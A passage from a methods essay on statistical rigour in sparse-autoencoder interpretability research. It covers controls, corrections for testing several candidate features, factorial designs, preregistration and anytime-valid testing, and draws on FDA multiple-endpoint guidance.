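- On film reviews, with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing. No layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the gap widened in later layers.
- On parts of speech, with 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. Much of this information is already present in the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and survives a pass through random layers.
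- On the locations of places, the team kept the embeddings of Pythia-160M and randomised the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. The trained model's final layers clearly beat the random ones.

In the sentiment experiment, BERT did not beat the random networks, so this probe's accuracy is not good evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment, although it may have. The experiments test one layer at a time. Researchers who report only the best of 12 layers should compare it with the best of the 12 layers in each random network.

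A random network may be too weak a control, since it is so unlike a trained one that many uninteresting results will beat it. In the location experiment, passing the embeddings through random layers lowered the explained variance to about 38%. A model whose layers left the embeddings unchanged would keep the full 45% and beat the control without computing anything about geography. The problem is worse in the running example, because a network with random weights writes gibberish. No direction would make it express uncertainty, so any steering effect would beat it.

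The paper calls removing such artifacts "a low bar" and recommends a control that matches the claim. Researchers can randomise one block of layers to see whether the result depends on that block, or use a partly trained version of the model to see whether the result depends on later training. For a claim about uncertainty, a version of the model that already writes fluent text but seldom hedges would be a stricter control than random weights.

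The paper also argues that no control of this kind can single out one explanation. It gives the example of a model that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. If researchers set B to zero, the output still matches the input, so A appears to explain the behaviour, and B appears to explain it if they set A to zero. Both explanations fit perfectly and could beat a random network. To tell them apart from the correct one, researchers have to set A to 1 while the input is 0. The output changes to 1, which rules out the explanation based on B alone. The same test on B rules out the explanation based on A alone.

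## Why a second candidate is tested separately

The top two features in the running example are nearly tied, with a 46% chance that the second has the larger true effect. Researchers may not want a paper to depend on just one of them. They might steer with both at once, average the two results, or keep the second feature in reserve, but each option changes what a positive result means. They can instead make the top feature the primary candidate and the second a secondary candidate, with its own hypothesis and test.

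### Four ways to merge two candidates

One way to merge the features is to add their directions and steer with the sum. To keep the change to the activations the same size, researchers divide the sum by its length, which is √2 for two perpendicular directions of length 1. If the steering step is small, the output changes roughly in proportion to the distance moved along each direction. To this first-order approximation, the effect of the combined direction is

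(t₁ + t₂) / √2

where t₁ and t₂ are the effects of steering with each feature alone. If the top feature has an effect of 0.10 and the second has none, the combination has an effect of about 0.07. Two features with effects of 0.05 each would also give 0.07, and so would a pair with effects of 0.20 and −0.10. The result can't tell researchers which feature acted. If they skip the division, the sum keeps the full 0.10, but the change to the activations is 41% longer, and any random direction used as a control has to be longer too.

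The combined direction may still be the better tool for steering. If the true effects are 0.072 and 0.066, as expected, its effect would be about 0.098, which a test could detect with about 410 prompts per arm instead of 750. A team that only wants to make the model hedge more has good reason to use it, but the combined direction's success is not evidence for a claim about the "uncertainty feature".

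In a pooled test, researchers intervene on each feature separately and average the two measured effects. Suppose they use 750 prompts per arm for each feature, and the true effects are 0.10 and zero. The true average is then 0.05, and with a standard error of 0.018, the measured average will be significant about 78% of the time. The researchers would then report that their uncertainty features raise the rate by five percentage points, when one raises it by ten and the other has no effect.

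The researchers could also test both features at 0.05 and claim success if either result is significant. When neither feature has an effect and the tests are independent, this raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to 9.75%. The chance is still about 9% if the two tests share an unsteered run. The reported effect would also tend to be too large, because the researchers will draw attention to the better result. If the two true effects were equal, the better of two measurements with 750 prompts per arm would be too high by about 0.015 on average.

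Substitution is harder to notice. Researchers test the top feature, find nothing, and move on to the second. The chance of a false positive is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, which is again 9.75%, but a paper that describes only the second test appears to have an error rate of 5%. The chance grows further if the researchers continue down the list until a feature passes.

| Form of merging | What a positive result supports | What goes wrong |
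|---|---|---|
| Summing the directions | The combined direction has an effect | Either feature could be responsible |
| Pooling the results | The average effect is not zero | The average may describe neither feature |
| Claiming success if either works | At least one feature has an effect, at a 9.75% error rate | The claim has two chances to succeed |
| Substituting the second for the first | The same, at the same error rate | Readers may see only one of the two tests |

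### How drug regulators treat several outcomes

The same problem arises in drug trials when a company measures several outcomes, or endpoints. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance document *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) asks companies to state in advance which results would count as success.

A treatment for burns might close wounds faster or reduce scarring, and either would be worth having. A trial that can succeed on either endpoint has two chances of a false positive, so the company has to control the error rate across both. Without correction, the FDA puts that rate at about 5% for two independent endpoints, because it counts only errors in the drug's favour, which have a 2.5% probability on each endpoint. Counting errors in both directions would give 9.75%.

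A company testing a migraine drug may have to show that it relieves both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. Requiring both results does not raise the error rate, because the drug can succeed in only one way, but it makes success harder. If two independent tests each have 80% power, the chance that both succeed is only 64%. In the running example, researchers who wanted to claim that both features work would need about 90% power for each test, which takes roughly 1,010 prompts per arm if the true effect is 0.072.

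A company can also combine several events into one endpoint, such as the first heart attack, stroke or death, much as a researcher can sum two directions. This requires only one test, but the drug may act mainly on the least important event. In RENAAL, a trial of losartan in people with diabetes and kidney disease, the combined endpoint was kidney failure, death or a doubling of creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. The doubling of creatinine accounted for 52% of first events and deaths for 29%. The FDA therefore wants companies to examine and report each component, and to plan a corrected test for any component they want to make a separate claim about.

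The comparison with drug trials is imperfect because two features are more like two drugs than two outcomes of one drug. According to the guidance, its methods generally apply to other kinds of multiple testing, such as several doses, but it does not cover trials that evaluate different drugs for one disease under a shared plan. Researchers might argue that two features named in advance, each with its own claim, should be tested at a 5% error rate each. That is reasonable if they will report both claims whatever the results, but not if they will give the name "uncertainty feature" to whichever one passes.

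### Fixed sequence, divided error rate and Holm

Researchers can test both candidates and still keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

In a fixed sequence, researchers test the primary candidate at 0.05 and then test the secondary candidate, also at 0.05, only if the primary passes. If the primary has no effect, they can make a false claim only if it passes its test, which has a 5% error rate. If the primary does have an effect, only the secondary can produce a false positive, and its test also has a 5% error rate, so neither test needs a stricter threshold.

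Researchers can divide the 0.05 error rate between the tests, for example 0.025 each. The shares can be unequal, but the researchers must choose them in advance. Each candidate can then pass or fail regardless of the other's result. Holm's method starts from an even split, but once one candidate passes at 0.025, the researchers test the other at 0.05.

The differences show up in three pairs of p-values:

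| Primary p-value | Secondary p-value | Fixed sequence confirms | 0.025 each confirms | Holm confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.004 | Both | Secondary | Both |
| 0.20 | 0.004 | Neither | Secondary | Secondary |
| 0.03 | 0.30 | Primary | Neither | Neither |

The fixed sequence helps when the researchers put the right candidate first. In the third row, the primary passes at 0.03 because they allocated none of the error rate to the secondary. In the second row, they cannot claim a strong secondary result because they put the wrong candidate first.

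In the running example, the order of the two features is close to random. If the true effects are exactly 0.072 and 0.066, and each test uses 750 prompts per arm, the fixed sequence has an 80% chance of confirming the primary and a 58% chance of confirming the secondary. Holm's method has a 76% chance for the primary and 70% for the secondary. Its chance of confirming at least one is 89%, compared with 80% for the fixed sequence. Holm's method is therefore better if either feature would interest the researchers. The fixed sequence is better if the paper is about the primary and the secondary would only add to it.

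As a compromise, the researchers could split the 0.05 unevenly, giving 0.04 to the primary and 0.01 to the secondary, and test either one at the full 0.05 once the other has passed. The FDA includes this weighted form of Holm's method among its options. It would confirm both candidates in the first row, the secondary in the second, and the primary in the third. But it would miss a primary with a p-value of 0.045 unless the secondary had passed at 0.01.

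The researchers have to choose one procedure before they see the results, and record the order of the tests if they use a fixed sequence. If they applied both the fixed sequence and Holm's method and reported whichever confirmed more, they would claim at least one effect whenever the primary's p-value was at most 0.05 or the secondary's was at most 0.025. If neither effect were real, this would happen 7.4% of the time.

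### When the primary fails and the secondary looks strong

If the researchers planned a fixed sequence and got p-values of 0.20 and 0.004, the second result would not count as statistically significant. The FDA reaches this conclusion in a more extreme case, with p-values of 0.59 for the first endpoint and 0.001 for the second. A company that ignored the first failure would have given itself two chances of success. The FDA adds that the Bonferroni method would have confirmed the second endpoint, but the company would have had to choose that method beforehand.

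A failed first test doesn't make the second feature any less likely to work. The second feature's p-value of 0.004, with 750 prompts per arm, corresponds to a measured effect of about 0.074. Before the test, the shrinkage formula gave an estimate of about 0.066, give or take 0.045, for its true effect. Combining the two gives an effect of about 0.072, give or take 0.022, so the feature almost certainly makes the model express more uncertainty, provided that the formula's assumptions hold. But the researchers can no longer present this as a confirmed result of a procedure with a 5% error rate.

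The researchers can still report the second feature's measured effect, as long as they say that the primary candidate failed and that the plan did not allow a formal test of the second. The FDA similarly accepts descriptive results in a drug's labelling, provided the wording does not imply a statistically rigorous conclusion. It also treats exploratory endpoints as a legitimate source of new hypotheses. Following up is easier for a feature than for a drug, because the researchers can make the feature the primary candidate of a new study and test it on another 750 prompts per arm, whereas a drug company would have to recruit new patients.

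### The case for testing features together

Separate tests make sense only if each feature is a meaningful unit, and often it isn't. An SAE can split one concept across several features. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a feature for punctuation splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. A general feature can also develop gaps, which is called absorption. For example, a feature that was active on all numbers may stop responding to dates once the SAE has learned a separate feature for dates. If an SAE had split uncertainty into features for doubts about dates, doubts about medicine and so on, each might have a small effect on a mixed set of prompts, and tests of single features could miss all of them.

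Splitting can result from the way SAEs are trained. Suppose an activation consists of two perpendicular parts, each of length 1. Describing it with two features adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty, but one feature pointing at the combination adds only √2, about 1.41. An SAE with room for more features can therefore lower its penalty by learning common combinations as well as their parts. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a case where 1,000 random features score better on the combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best possible set of two. It found no study establishing that the split features in this case play different causal roles.

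Another SAE might also divide the same concept differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) ablates a feature in one SAE and the matching feature in a second SAE, trained on the same layer from a different random starting point. It measures the mismatch as the squared distance between the two effects divided by the squared size of the original effect. One feature may correspond to several in the second SAE, so the study also builds replacements from weighted sums of features. A claim about a group of features could hold in another SAE even if a claim about a single numbered feature depends on one training run.

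Redundancy is a separate argument for testing features together, and it applies mainly to ablation. If two parts of a network can do the same job, removing one may change nothing because the other takes over. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a well-known case in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, and the correct next word is "Mary". Three attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens, are mainly responsible for producing the correct name. The model normally scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the other name, and removing all three heads lowers this lead by only 0.28.

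When the three main heads are removed, eight backup heads make up for the loss, and their direct contribution to the lead rises from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but held the backups at their normal output, the lead fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A researcher who ablated one head at a time would have underestimated the importance of both groups.

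To find such backups, Gong and colleagues rank heads by how much each one's ablation effect grows once the main heads are removed. This ranking identified the eight known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.67 for the best attribution method that used only the intact model. The score fell to 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads rather than to any disturbance of the model.

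SAE features don't necessarily behave like attention heads. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), which concerns SAE features in a model trained on single-cell biological data, cites an earlier study of feature pairs from the same biological pathway. Removing both features always had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, with a median ratio of 0.74 across 20 pairs. This is also called redundancy, but it is the opposite of the pattern in GPT-2. Each feature has a visible effect when removed alone, and adding the two effects counts their overlap twice. Testing one component at a time would have found these features but missed the backup heads.

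### A set as its own hypothesis

Researchers who expect splitting or backups can test a set of features as a single hypothesis. Before the test, they fix which features belong to the set, the weight of each one and the total length of the steering vector. The set might be the top feature and every other feature in the top 25 whose direction is close to it. The control is a random set of the same size, built and scaled in the same way. A pass supports the claim that steering with this set makes the model express more uncertainty, but it doesn't show which members are responsible.

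Researchers who test two features as a set can test each feature afterwards without raising the error rate. They can test the set at 0.05 and, only if the result is significant, test its two members with Holm's method at 0.05. The FDA calls this kind of plan gatekeeping. If the set has no effect, the first test limits the chance of any false claim to 5%. If it does, Holm's method limits false claims about the members. As in any fixed sequence, a failed first test rules out the later ones, so if two features had opposite effects that cancelled out in the set, the researchers would never get to test them separately.

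A set adds little if its members are near-duplicates. Two directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of c (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular) have a sum of length √(2 + 2c), so the first-order effect of the combination is

(t₁ + t₂) / √(2 + 2c)

If two features each have an effect of 0.07, their combination has an effect of 0.10 when they are perpendicular but only 0.07 when they are identical. In the second case, either feature alone has the same effect as the pair.

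### The two-by-two design

A set can't show how its members work together. For that, researchers need to run the model four ways on comparable prompts, with neither feature, with the top feature, with the second feature, and with both. Each feature must have the same strength in the combined run as it has alone. The interaction is

rate with both − rate with top only − rate with second only + rate with neither

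If the two effects simply add up, the interaction is zero. These invented rates of expressed uncertainty show what different patterns would look like:

| Pattern | Neither | Top only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the top feature acts | 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| The effects add up | 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 0 |
| Either feature is enough | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% | −10 points |
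| Both features are needed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 65% | +15 points |

The combined run alone can't distinguish the first pattern from the third, since both give 60%. In an ablation study, two features that can each compensate for the loss of the other would show the reverse of the last row, with the rate falling only when researchers remove both. An interaction can also come from the scale of measurement. A rate can't go above 100%, so two features that each raise it from 50% to 80% must have a negative interaction.

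If the effects add up, this design needs fewer answers than separate tests. Each answer helps measure both effects, because the researchers can compare runs with and without the top feature both when the second is present and when it is absent. With 375 prompts for each of the four conditions, or 1,500 answers in all, they can measure both effects as precisely as two separate tests with 3,000 answers in total. Measuring the interaction takes more data, because the estimate combines the noise of four rates. Detecting an interaction of 0.072 with 80% power would take about 1,500 prompts per condition, or 6,000 answers in all, and detecting one half that size would take four times as many. A small study that finds no significant interaction therefore provides little evidence that the effects add up.

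*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) extends this idea to 16 features at a time. It proves that effects add up exactly if the rest of the network's computation, including the measured behaviour, is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Real networks are more complicated, so the paper measures the share of the variation in behaviour that individual effects don't explain, averaged over all combinations of features. In the two-by-two examples, this share is zero for the first two patterns and one third for the other two.

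Researchers tested six behaviours in each of three language models. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features and measured the effect of removing each of 384 random subsets of them. They then fitted a model of the features' individual effects to 256 of the results. On the other 128, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the subsets averaged 0.978. Adding a term for every pair of features raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 combinations of behaviour and model. So when researchers remove features that are already active, the individual effects usually predict the joint effect well.

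Steering was much less predictable. Ma and colleagues took 16 steering directions from an earlier study and tried 1,024 combinations of them in Llama 3.1 8B, measuring the response on 1,400 exam-style questions. Individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and the rank correlation was 0.587. Including pairs raised the correlation to 0.779 but still left 39% of the variation unexplained. Some of that is fitting error, and the experiment covers one set of directions in one language model. Even so, the joint effect of steering with two features may not be the sum of their separate effects.

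### Steering with more features

If the ranking reliably identified useful features, adding the next few from the list should help. Liu, Wang and Zou tested this in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026), using four ranking scores on two small language models. The tasks were to make the model follow the text in its prompt over what it had memorized, write more positively, and produce less toxic text. For each score, they steered with the top 100 features, then the top 200, and so on up to 1,500. Success generally rose quickly at first and then levelled off, and in some cases it fell. None of the four scores gave steady improvement as the set grew.

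Liu and colleagues then fixed the set size at 100, kept the top 50 features and drew the other 50 at random from those ranked 51st to 150th. Over 32 such draws, some of the half-random sets did better than the top 100. They take this as direct evidence that better sets exist, but it is weaker than it sounds because the best of 32 results benefits from luck. Even if the top 100 were truly better than every half-random set by two standard errors, the best of the 32 would still match its score about half the time.

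Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to splitting, in which some parts of a concept rank high and others rank low. Their method takes the highest-ranked features, adds the features whose directions are most similar, and gives these neighbours less weight. It improved on the plain top-ranked set in all 24 combinations of model, task and score, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. The consistency is more convincing than the individual gains, many of which are small compared with the variation between runs. Their method also had an extra setting to tune, the number of neighbours, which they chose on validation data for each task.

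A set of controls tested Gemma 2 2B on the toxicity task, with features ranked by difference in means. The success rate was 70.2% with neighbours, 68.6% for the plain top-ranked set, 67.0% when random features replaced the neighbours, 66.2% with ten times as many features, and 65.6% with the highest-ranked features alone. The neighbours therefore did more than make the set larger. However, the main results give 73.8% for the plain set with the same model, task and score, so the two comparisons must differ in some way.

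Success with one of these sets is poor evidence about any single feature in it, because the set can work even if some of its features contribute nothing. Among the top five features for reducing toxicity, one responds to strong anger and another to vulgar sexual language, but the other three respond to creativity in art and design, differing perspectives in relationships, and medical test results.

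Combining features may not help either, even when they are chosen by their meaning. In one experiment, researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct bring up the Eiffel Tower whatever the question. They searched SAEs at seven layers and found 19 features that clearly referred to the tower. They first steered with one feature from layer 15, then with two from different layers, and finally with eight from four layers, using an automated search to set the strengths. A language model graded the answers for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and fluency.

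Steering with two or eight features was only marginally better overall than steering with one. The answers were more fluent and followed instructions better, but mentioned the tower slightly less. The researchers suggest that the features may be redundant, or that the search missed the best strengths because the grades were noisy. Running the second feature alone, at the strength it had in the pair, would have helped to tell these explanations apart. If it worked about as well as the layer 15 feature and the pair did no better than either, the features would be redundant. If it did nothing alone, only one of the two features would have been useful at those strengths.

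## Fixing the candidates and the test in advance

New prompts protect a test from selection bias only if the researchers decide what to test before they see the answers. If they can still redefine the outcome, drop some prompts or swap the two candidates afterwards, they can use the test data to choose the result, which brings the bias back.

### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain how researchers can make this mistake while running only one test. They compare four procedures, where y is the data, T is the test statistic and φ is the set of analytic choices:

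| Procedure | In symbols |
|---|---|
| One test with nothing to choose | T(y) |
| One test, with every choice made beforehand | T(y; φ) |
| One test, with choices that depend on the data | T(y; φ(y)) |
| Many tests, of which the researchers report the best | T(y; φ_best(y)) |

Researchers accused of running many tests often reply, truthfully, that they ran only one. Gelman and Loken answer that a different test might have seemed just as natural if the data had been different.

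Suppose half of the test prompts in the running example ask about dates and half about medicine. The researchers notice that steering seems to raise expressed uncertainty mainly on the date questions. They can easily think of a reason for this, so they run one test on those questions. If the effect had shown up mainly on the medical questions, or equally on both, they would have tested that instead. If the feature has no effect and they always test the strongest-looking pattern, they will get a false positive about 11.5% of the time, the same rate as if they had run all three tests and reported the best one.

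Gelman and Loken discuss a study reporting that the link between men's arm circumference and their views on redistributing wealth depended on social class. In the American sample, this result became significant only after the researchers removed two survey questions whose answers correlated weakly with the rest. The questions may well have been unreliable, but the researchers might have kept them if the result had already been significant. Gelman and Loken also discuss Bem's experiments on extrasensory perception. Bem had replied to critics that his hypothesis was specific, directional and based on earlier studies. Gelman and Loken accept this account of his motives, but point out that many other results, such as a difference between men and women, would also have fitted his theory.

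The claim that a feature makes the model express more uncertainty is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that the model uses more hedging words, gives wider ranges for dates or declines to answer more often.

Fixing the candidates and the test in advance prevents researchers from testing a subgroup because its results look good, promoting the secondary candidate when the primary fails, or collecting answers until the p-value drops below 0.05. The test still has its ordinary 5% false-positive rate, and a plan doesn't make up for a sample that is too small. Gelman and Loken write that forking paths matter less when effects are large and measurements are precise. For example, if steering raised the rate from 50% to 90% on 1,000 prompts, the choice of subgroup would hardly matter.

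### Private plans, preregistration and registered reports

A privately written plan keeps the error rate at 5% if the team follows it. Preregistration adds a dated record, so others can compare the paper with the plan. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan before anyone knows the results and decides then whether to publish, which keeps negative results from going unpublished.

Researchers use "preregistered" for records of very different strength. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), it means that the team wrote a prediction to a file before collecting the data and stored the file's timestamp and hash in its own repository. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The paper discloses that these are local records, not entries in a third-party registry. Outsiders can check that the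 file still matches the hash, but they have to trust the team about the date.

*Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) is stricter. Its main estimates were tabulated on 12 September 2026, and its analysis plan was fixed later that day, before any inferential statistics were calculated. Because the estimates had already been seen, the paper does not call the plan preregistered.

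### A plan for the running example

The researchers have finished their search and have not yet collected any test data. A complete plan could look like this:

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Candidate pool | The 1,000 features in the search, all from one SAE |
| Ranking score | Rate of expressed uncertainty with steering minus rate without, on 50 prompts each |
| Tie-break | The feature with the lower index number ranks higher |
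| Primary candidate | The top feature (+0.36) |
| Secondary candidate | The second feature (+0.33), with its own hypothesis |
| Order of tests | Primary at 0.05, then secondary at 0.05 only if the primary passes |
| Layer and steering strength | The same as in the search |
| Outcome | Average score (1, ½ or 0) from a grader of a different model family, over all answers |
| Control | Random directions of the same length, with a new one for each prompt |
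| Sample size | 1,000 new prompts for each of four conditions: no steering, random directions, primary, secondary |
| Stopping rule | Collect all 4,000 answers, then analyse them once |
| Pass | A rate at least 0.044 above both the unsteered rate and the random-direction rate |
| Failure | Any smaller difference from either |
| No verdict | More than 10% of the answers with that feature are incoherent |

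The pool, score and tie-break describe a search that is already over. The test would be valid without them, but readers need them to judge how much selection came before it. The tie-break matters because rates from 50 answers nearly always come in steps of 0.02, so about one such search in four would end with a tie for first place. If the researchers then picked the feature with the clearer examples, they would add a choice that nobody could reconstruct.

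With 1,000 prompts per condition, a difference between two rates has a standard error of 0.022, and 1.96 times that is 0.044. If the primary candidate's true effect is 0.072 and random directions have no effect on average, each of the two comparisons has a 90% chance of passing, and both pass 83% of the time. With 750 prompts per condition, the chance that both pass falls to 69%. The true effect could be smaller than expected, and averaging over the possible effect sizes lowers the 83% to about 65%.

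The plan should also state what result would show that the feature has no meaningful effect, because a failed test alone does not show this. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistical practice, advises researchers to decide beforehand on the smallest effect they would care about. Suppose they choose five percentage points (0.05). The 95% interval extends 0.044 on either side of the estimate, so a measured effect below 0.006 would put the whole interval below 0.05, and the researchers could conclude that the feature does not raise the rate by a meaningful amount. If the true effect is zero, the measured effect will fall below 0.006 about 60% of the time. Results between 0.006 and 0.044 would be inconclusive.

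Writing down unwelcome outcomes in advance makes them harder to explain away. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) committed a dated plan before every paid experiment, including what would be concluded from null and adverse results. Two of its published verdicts came from branches of the plan the team says it would have preferred not to reach.

The plan needs to include the steering strength because changing it can change what a feature appears to mean. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) showed in two small models that a label that seems right at one typical strength may not fit at another. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* used ablation partly because it has no strength to tune, but ablation does not suit the running example, where the claim is about steering.

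### How much the other settings can matter

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures how much a conclusion depends on settings that a plan would fix in advance. It looks for circuits in GPT-2 small, which are sets of connections that together account for a behaviour. The behaviour here is the Mary and John task described earlier.

Mahale varied seven settings, using only values from published implementations:

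- the objective that guides the search for a circuit
- the method of ablation
- the altered prompts that some ablation methods need
- the metric that scores the circuit
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which selects the prompts

This gave 18,480 combinations. One of the seven search objectives crashed on every run, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 produced a result.

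A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour is located and how many components it involves. The flip rate is the chance that two combinations, drawn at random, lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of circuits and n_c is the number that led to statement c. The flip rate was 73.2%, compared with a maximum of 88.9% for the nine statements that occurred. Early layers were the main location in 47.9% of the circuits and late layers in 43.6%. Two competent teams could therefore easily publish opposite conclusions about the same model. Fixing one setting helps surprisingly little:

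| Setting that everyone shares | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Scoring metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Altered prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits had a flip rate of 38.2% on the same comparison, so the search does better than random selection. One of the four metrics accounts for 52% of the circuits that met the threshold, so the exact figures depend on an uneven mix. The study also covers only one task in one small model, and nobody has made the same measurement for choosing an SAE feature on that task and model.

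When two metrics give different answers, a plan fixed in advance prevents a team from looking at both and publishing the one it prefers, but the disagreement remains. Researchers who want to claim that a result holds under any reasonable metric therefore have to include several metrics in the plan and state how many must support the claim.

### When to stop collecting answers

Steering experiments produce answers one at a time, and researchers are often tempted to check the results as they come in. If they run an ordinary significance test after every 100 prompts per condition and stop as soon as the p-value is below 0.05, the chance of a false positive within ten tests is 19% instead of 5%. With no limit on the number of tests, it would eventually approach 100%.

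*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* recommends choosing a method based on when researchers plan to look at the data. If the sample size is fixed, an ordinary test is fine. If they plan a few interim looks, they can use a group-sequential design, which applies a stricter threshold at each look. For example, with one look halfway through and one at the end, a p-value threshold of 0.029 at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. If they want to monitor the data continuously, they need a confidence sequence.

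A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true value. Researchers can therefore stop whenever they like. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applied this method to interpretability experiments. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version extends on either side of the average by

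√(log(2/δ_n) / 2n), with δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

where n is the number of observations so far and δ is the permitted error rate. The shares δ_n add up to δ over all sample sizes, so the total chance of ever missing the true value is at most δ.

A more efficient version uses betting. To test whether the true average could be m, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each new score B_t before it arrives. The score multiplies the capital by 1 + λ_t(B_t − m), where λ_t is the size of the bet. With m = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, a score of 1 multiplies the capital by 1.25 and a score of 0 multiplies it by 0.75. If the true average is m, the capital does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The confidence sequence consists of every m for which the capital has not reached 20.

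Asiaee tested both versions on circuits in GPT-2 small. For a circuit of 13 attention heads, the betting version needed 102 samples to confirm that restoring the circuit recovers at least 90% of the normal behaviour, and the simple version needed 1,875. The guarantee covers only the metric and the kind of intervention the researchers chose. In an image-recognition experiment, one simplified network matched the original 99% of the time under mild interventions and 69% under severe ones.

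Asiaee also ran each version 500 times to see how often it contained the true value. The betting version did so in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the setup. Asiaee describes this as at or above the nominal level, but 93% is below it if that level was the 95% used elsewhere in the paper.

The running example would benefit less, because a yes-or-no answer with a rate near one half varies as much as possible, whereas the scores in Asiaee's circuit experiment were close to 1 and varied little. With 1,000 prompts, each answered with and without steering, the simple sequence would give an interval of ±0.19. A sequence that accounts for the actual variance and is tuned to this sample size would give about ±0.07, compared with ±0.044 for an ordinary interval. The plan above fixes the sample size because 4,000 short answers take little compute. If each answer took an hour of an agent's work, stopping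 early would be worth the wider interval. Researchers who stop because the effect looks large will still tend to overestimate it, though the interval remains valid.

Asiaee suggests three options for scanning K components and selecting the best. Researchers can give each component an error rate of δ/K, stop sampling components that are clearly behind, or use a method that limits the false discovery rate at any stopping time. With K = 1,000, the first option widens the simple interval at 1,000 prompts only from ±0.19 to ±0.22. But with the original search's 50 prompts per feature, the interval would be ±0.87, too wide to show that any feature was clearly behind another. A team that will test its selected feature on new data can drop weak features without first showing that they are clearly behind.

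Khera applied the third option to SAE features in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*. The procedure ablates each feature on a growing number of examples and computes an e-value, which works like the gambler's capital. With K candidates, it keeps the largest set of k features whose e-values are all at least K/(0.05k). This limits the false discovery rate to 5% however the features are correlated. On the Mary and John task, Khera tested 89 candidates in GPT-2 small and kept six, so each of the six had an e-value of at least 297. Published interpretations of five of them relate directly to the task.

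Khera reports that knockoffs, the synthetic copies that Enkhbayar used, selected no features from the same data. The comparison may be unfair, because with a target of 5% and the formula Enkhbayar used, knockoffs must select either at least 20 features or none, so they could not have selected just six.

### Reporting changes and unplanned findings

Researchers often have good reasons to depart from a plan. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) preregistered its hypotheses and analyses on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, but later found a text-matching bug that had created a false gap of 48 percentage points in one of its scores. A team should fix such a bug even if the plan did not mention it.

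The paper includes a log of changes, including a different main statistical model. The plan called for new data in a second phase, but the team reused 600 items from the first. They therefore report those results as descriptive only and did not run the registered tests on them.

A change does little harm if the researchers make it before seeing any result that it could affect. Mahale's log records the date of every change and whether the researchers had already seen such a result. If they had, they should report the analysis with and without the change. For example, if the grader in the running example turned out to misread answers in bullet points, the paper would give the effect with the original grader and with the repaired one, so readers could see how much the repair contributed.

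Long logs of amendments take work to read. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) lists 147 amendments to its plan and records how the team verified each one. This is unusually open, but with so many changes, readers can no longer learn much about any particular number from the label "registered". The paper partly solves this by grading results by the strength of their evidence, with preregistered and audited results at the top and results from a single random seed at the bottom.

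It also helps to label features by the tests they have passed. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) calls a feature a "candidate" after the ranking, "validated" after it passes on new data and against matched controls, and "causal" only after it also passes intervention tests. If the researchers in the running example noticed that steering works best on date questions, they could report this as exploratory and say how many groups of prompts they checked. To claim it as a finding, they would make it the primary hypothesis of another test.

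### Interpretability studies that tried it

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a pipeline called Predict–Intervene–Validate. Researchers derive a prediction from their proposed mechanism and register it before generating the test data. They then intervene on the network with controls, and finally check whether the claim holds in new conditions without retuning anything. Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, and the registered prediction scored 0.97 on 300 fresh models, where guessing would score 0.5. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. If Bugaud had published only the two that passed, readers could not have told how selective the process was.

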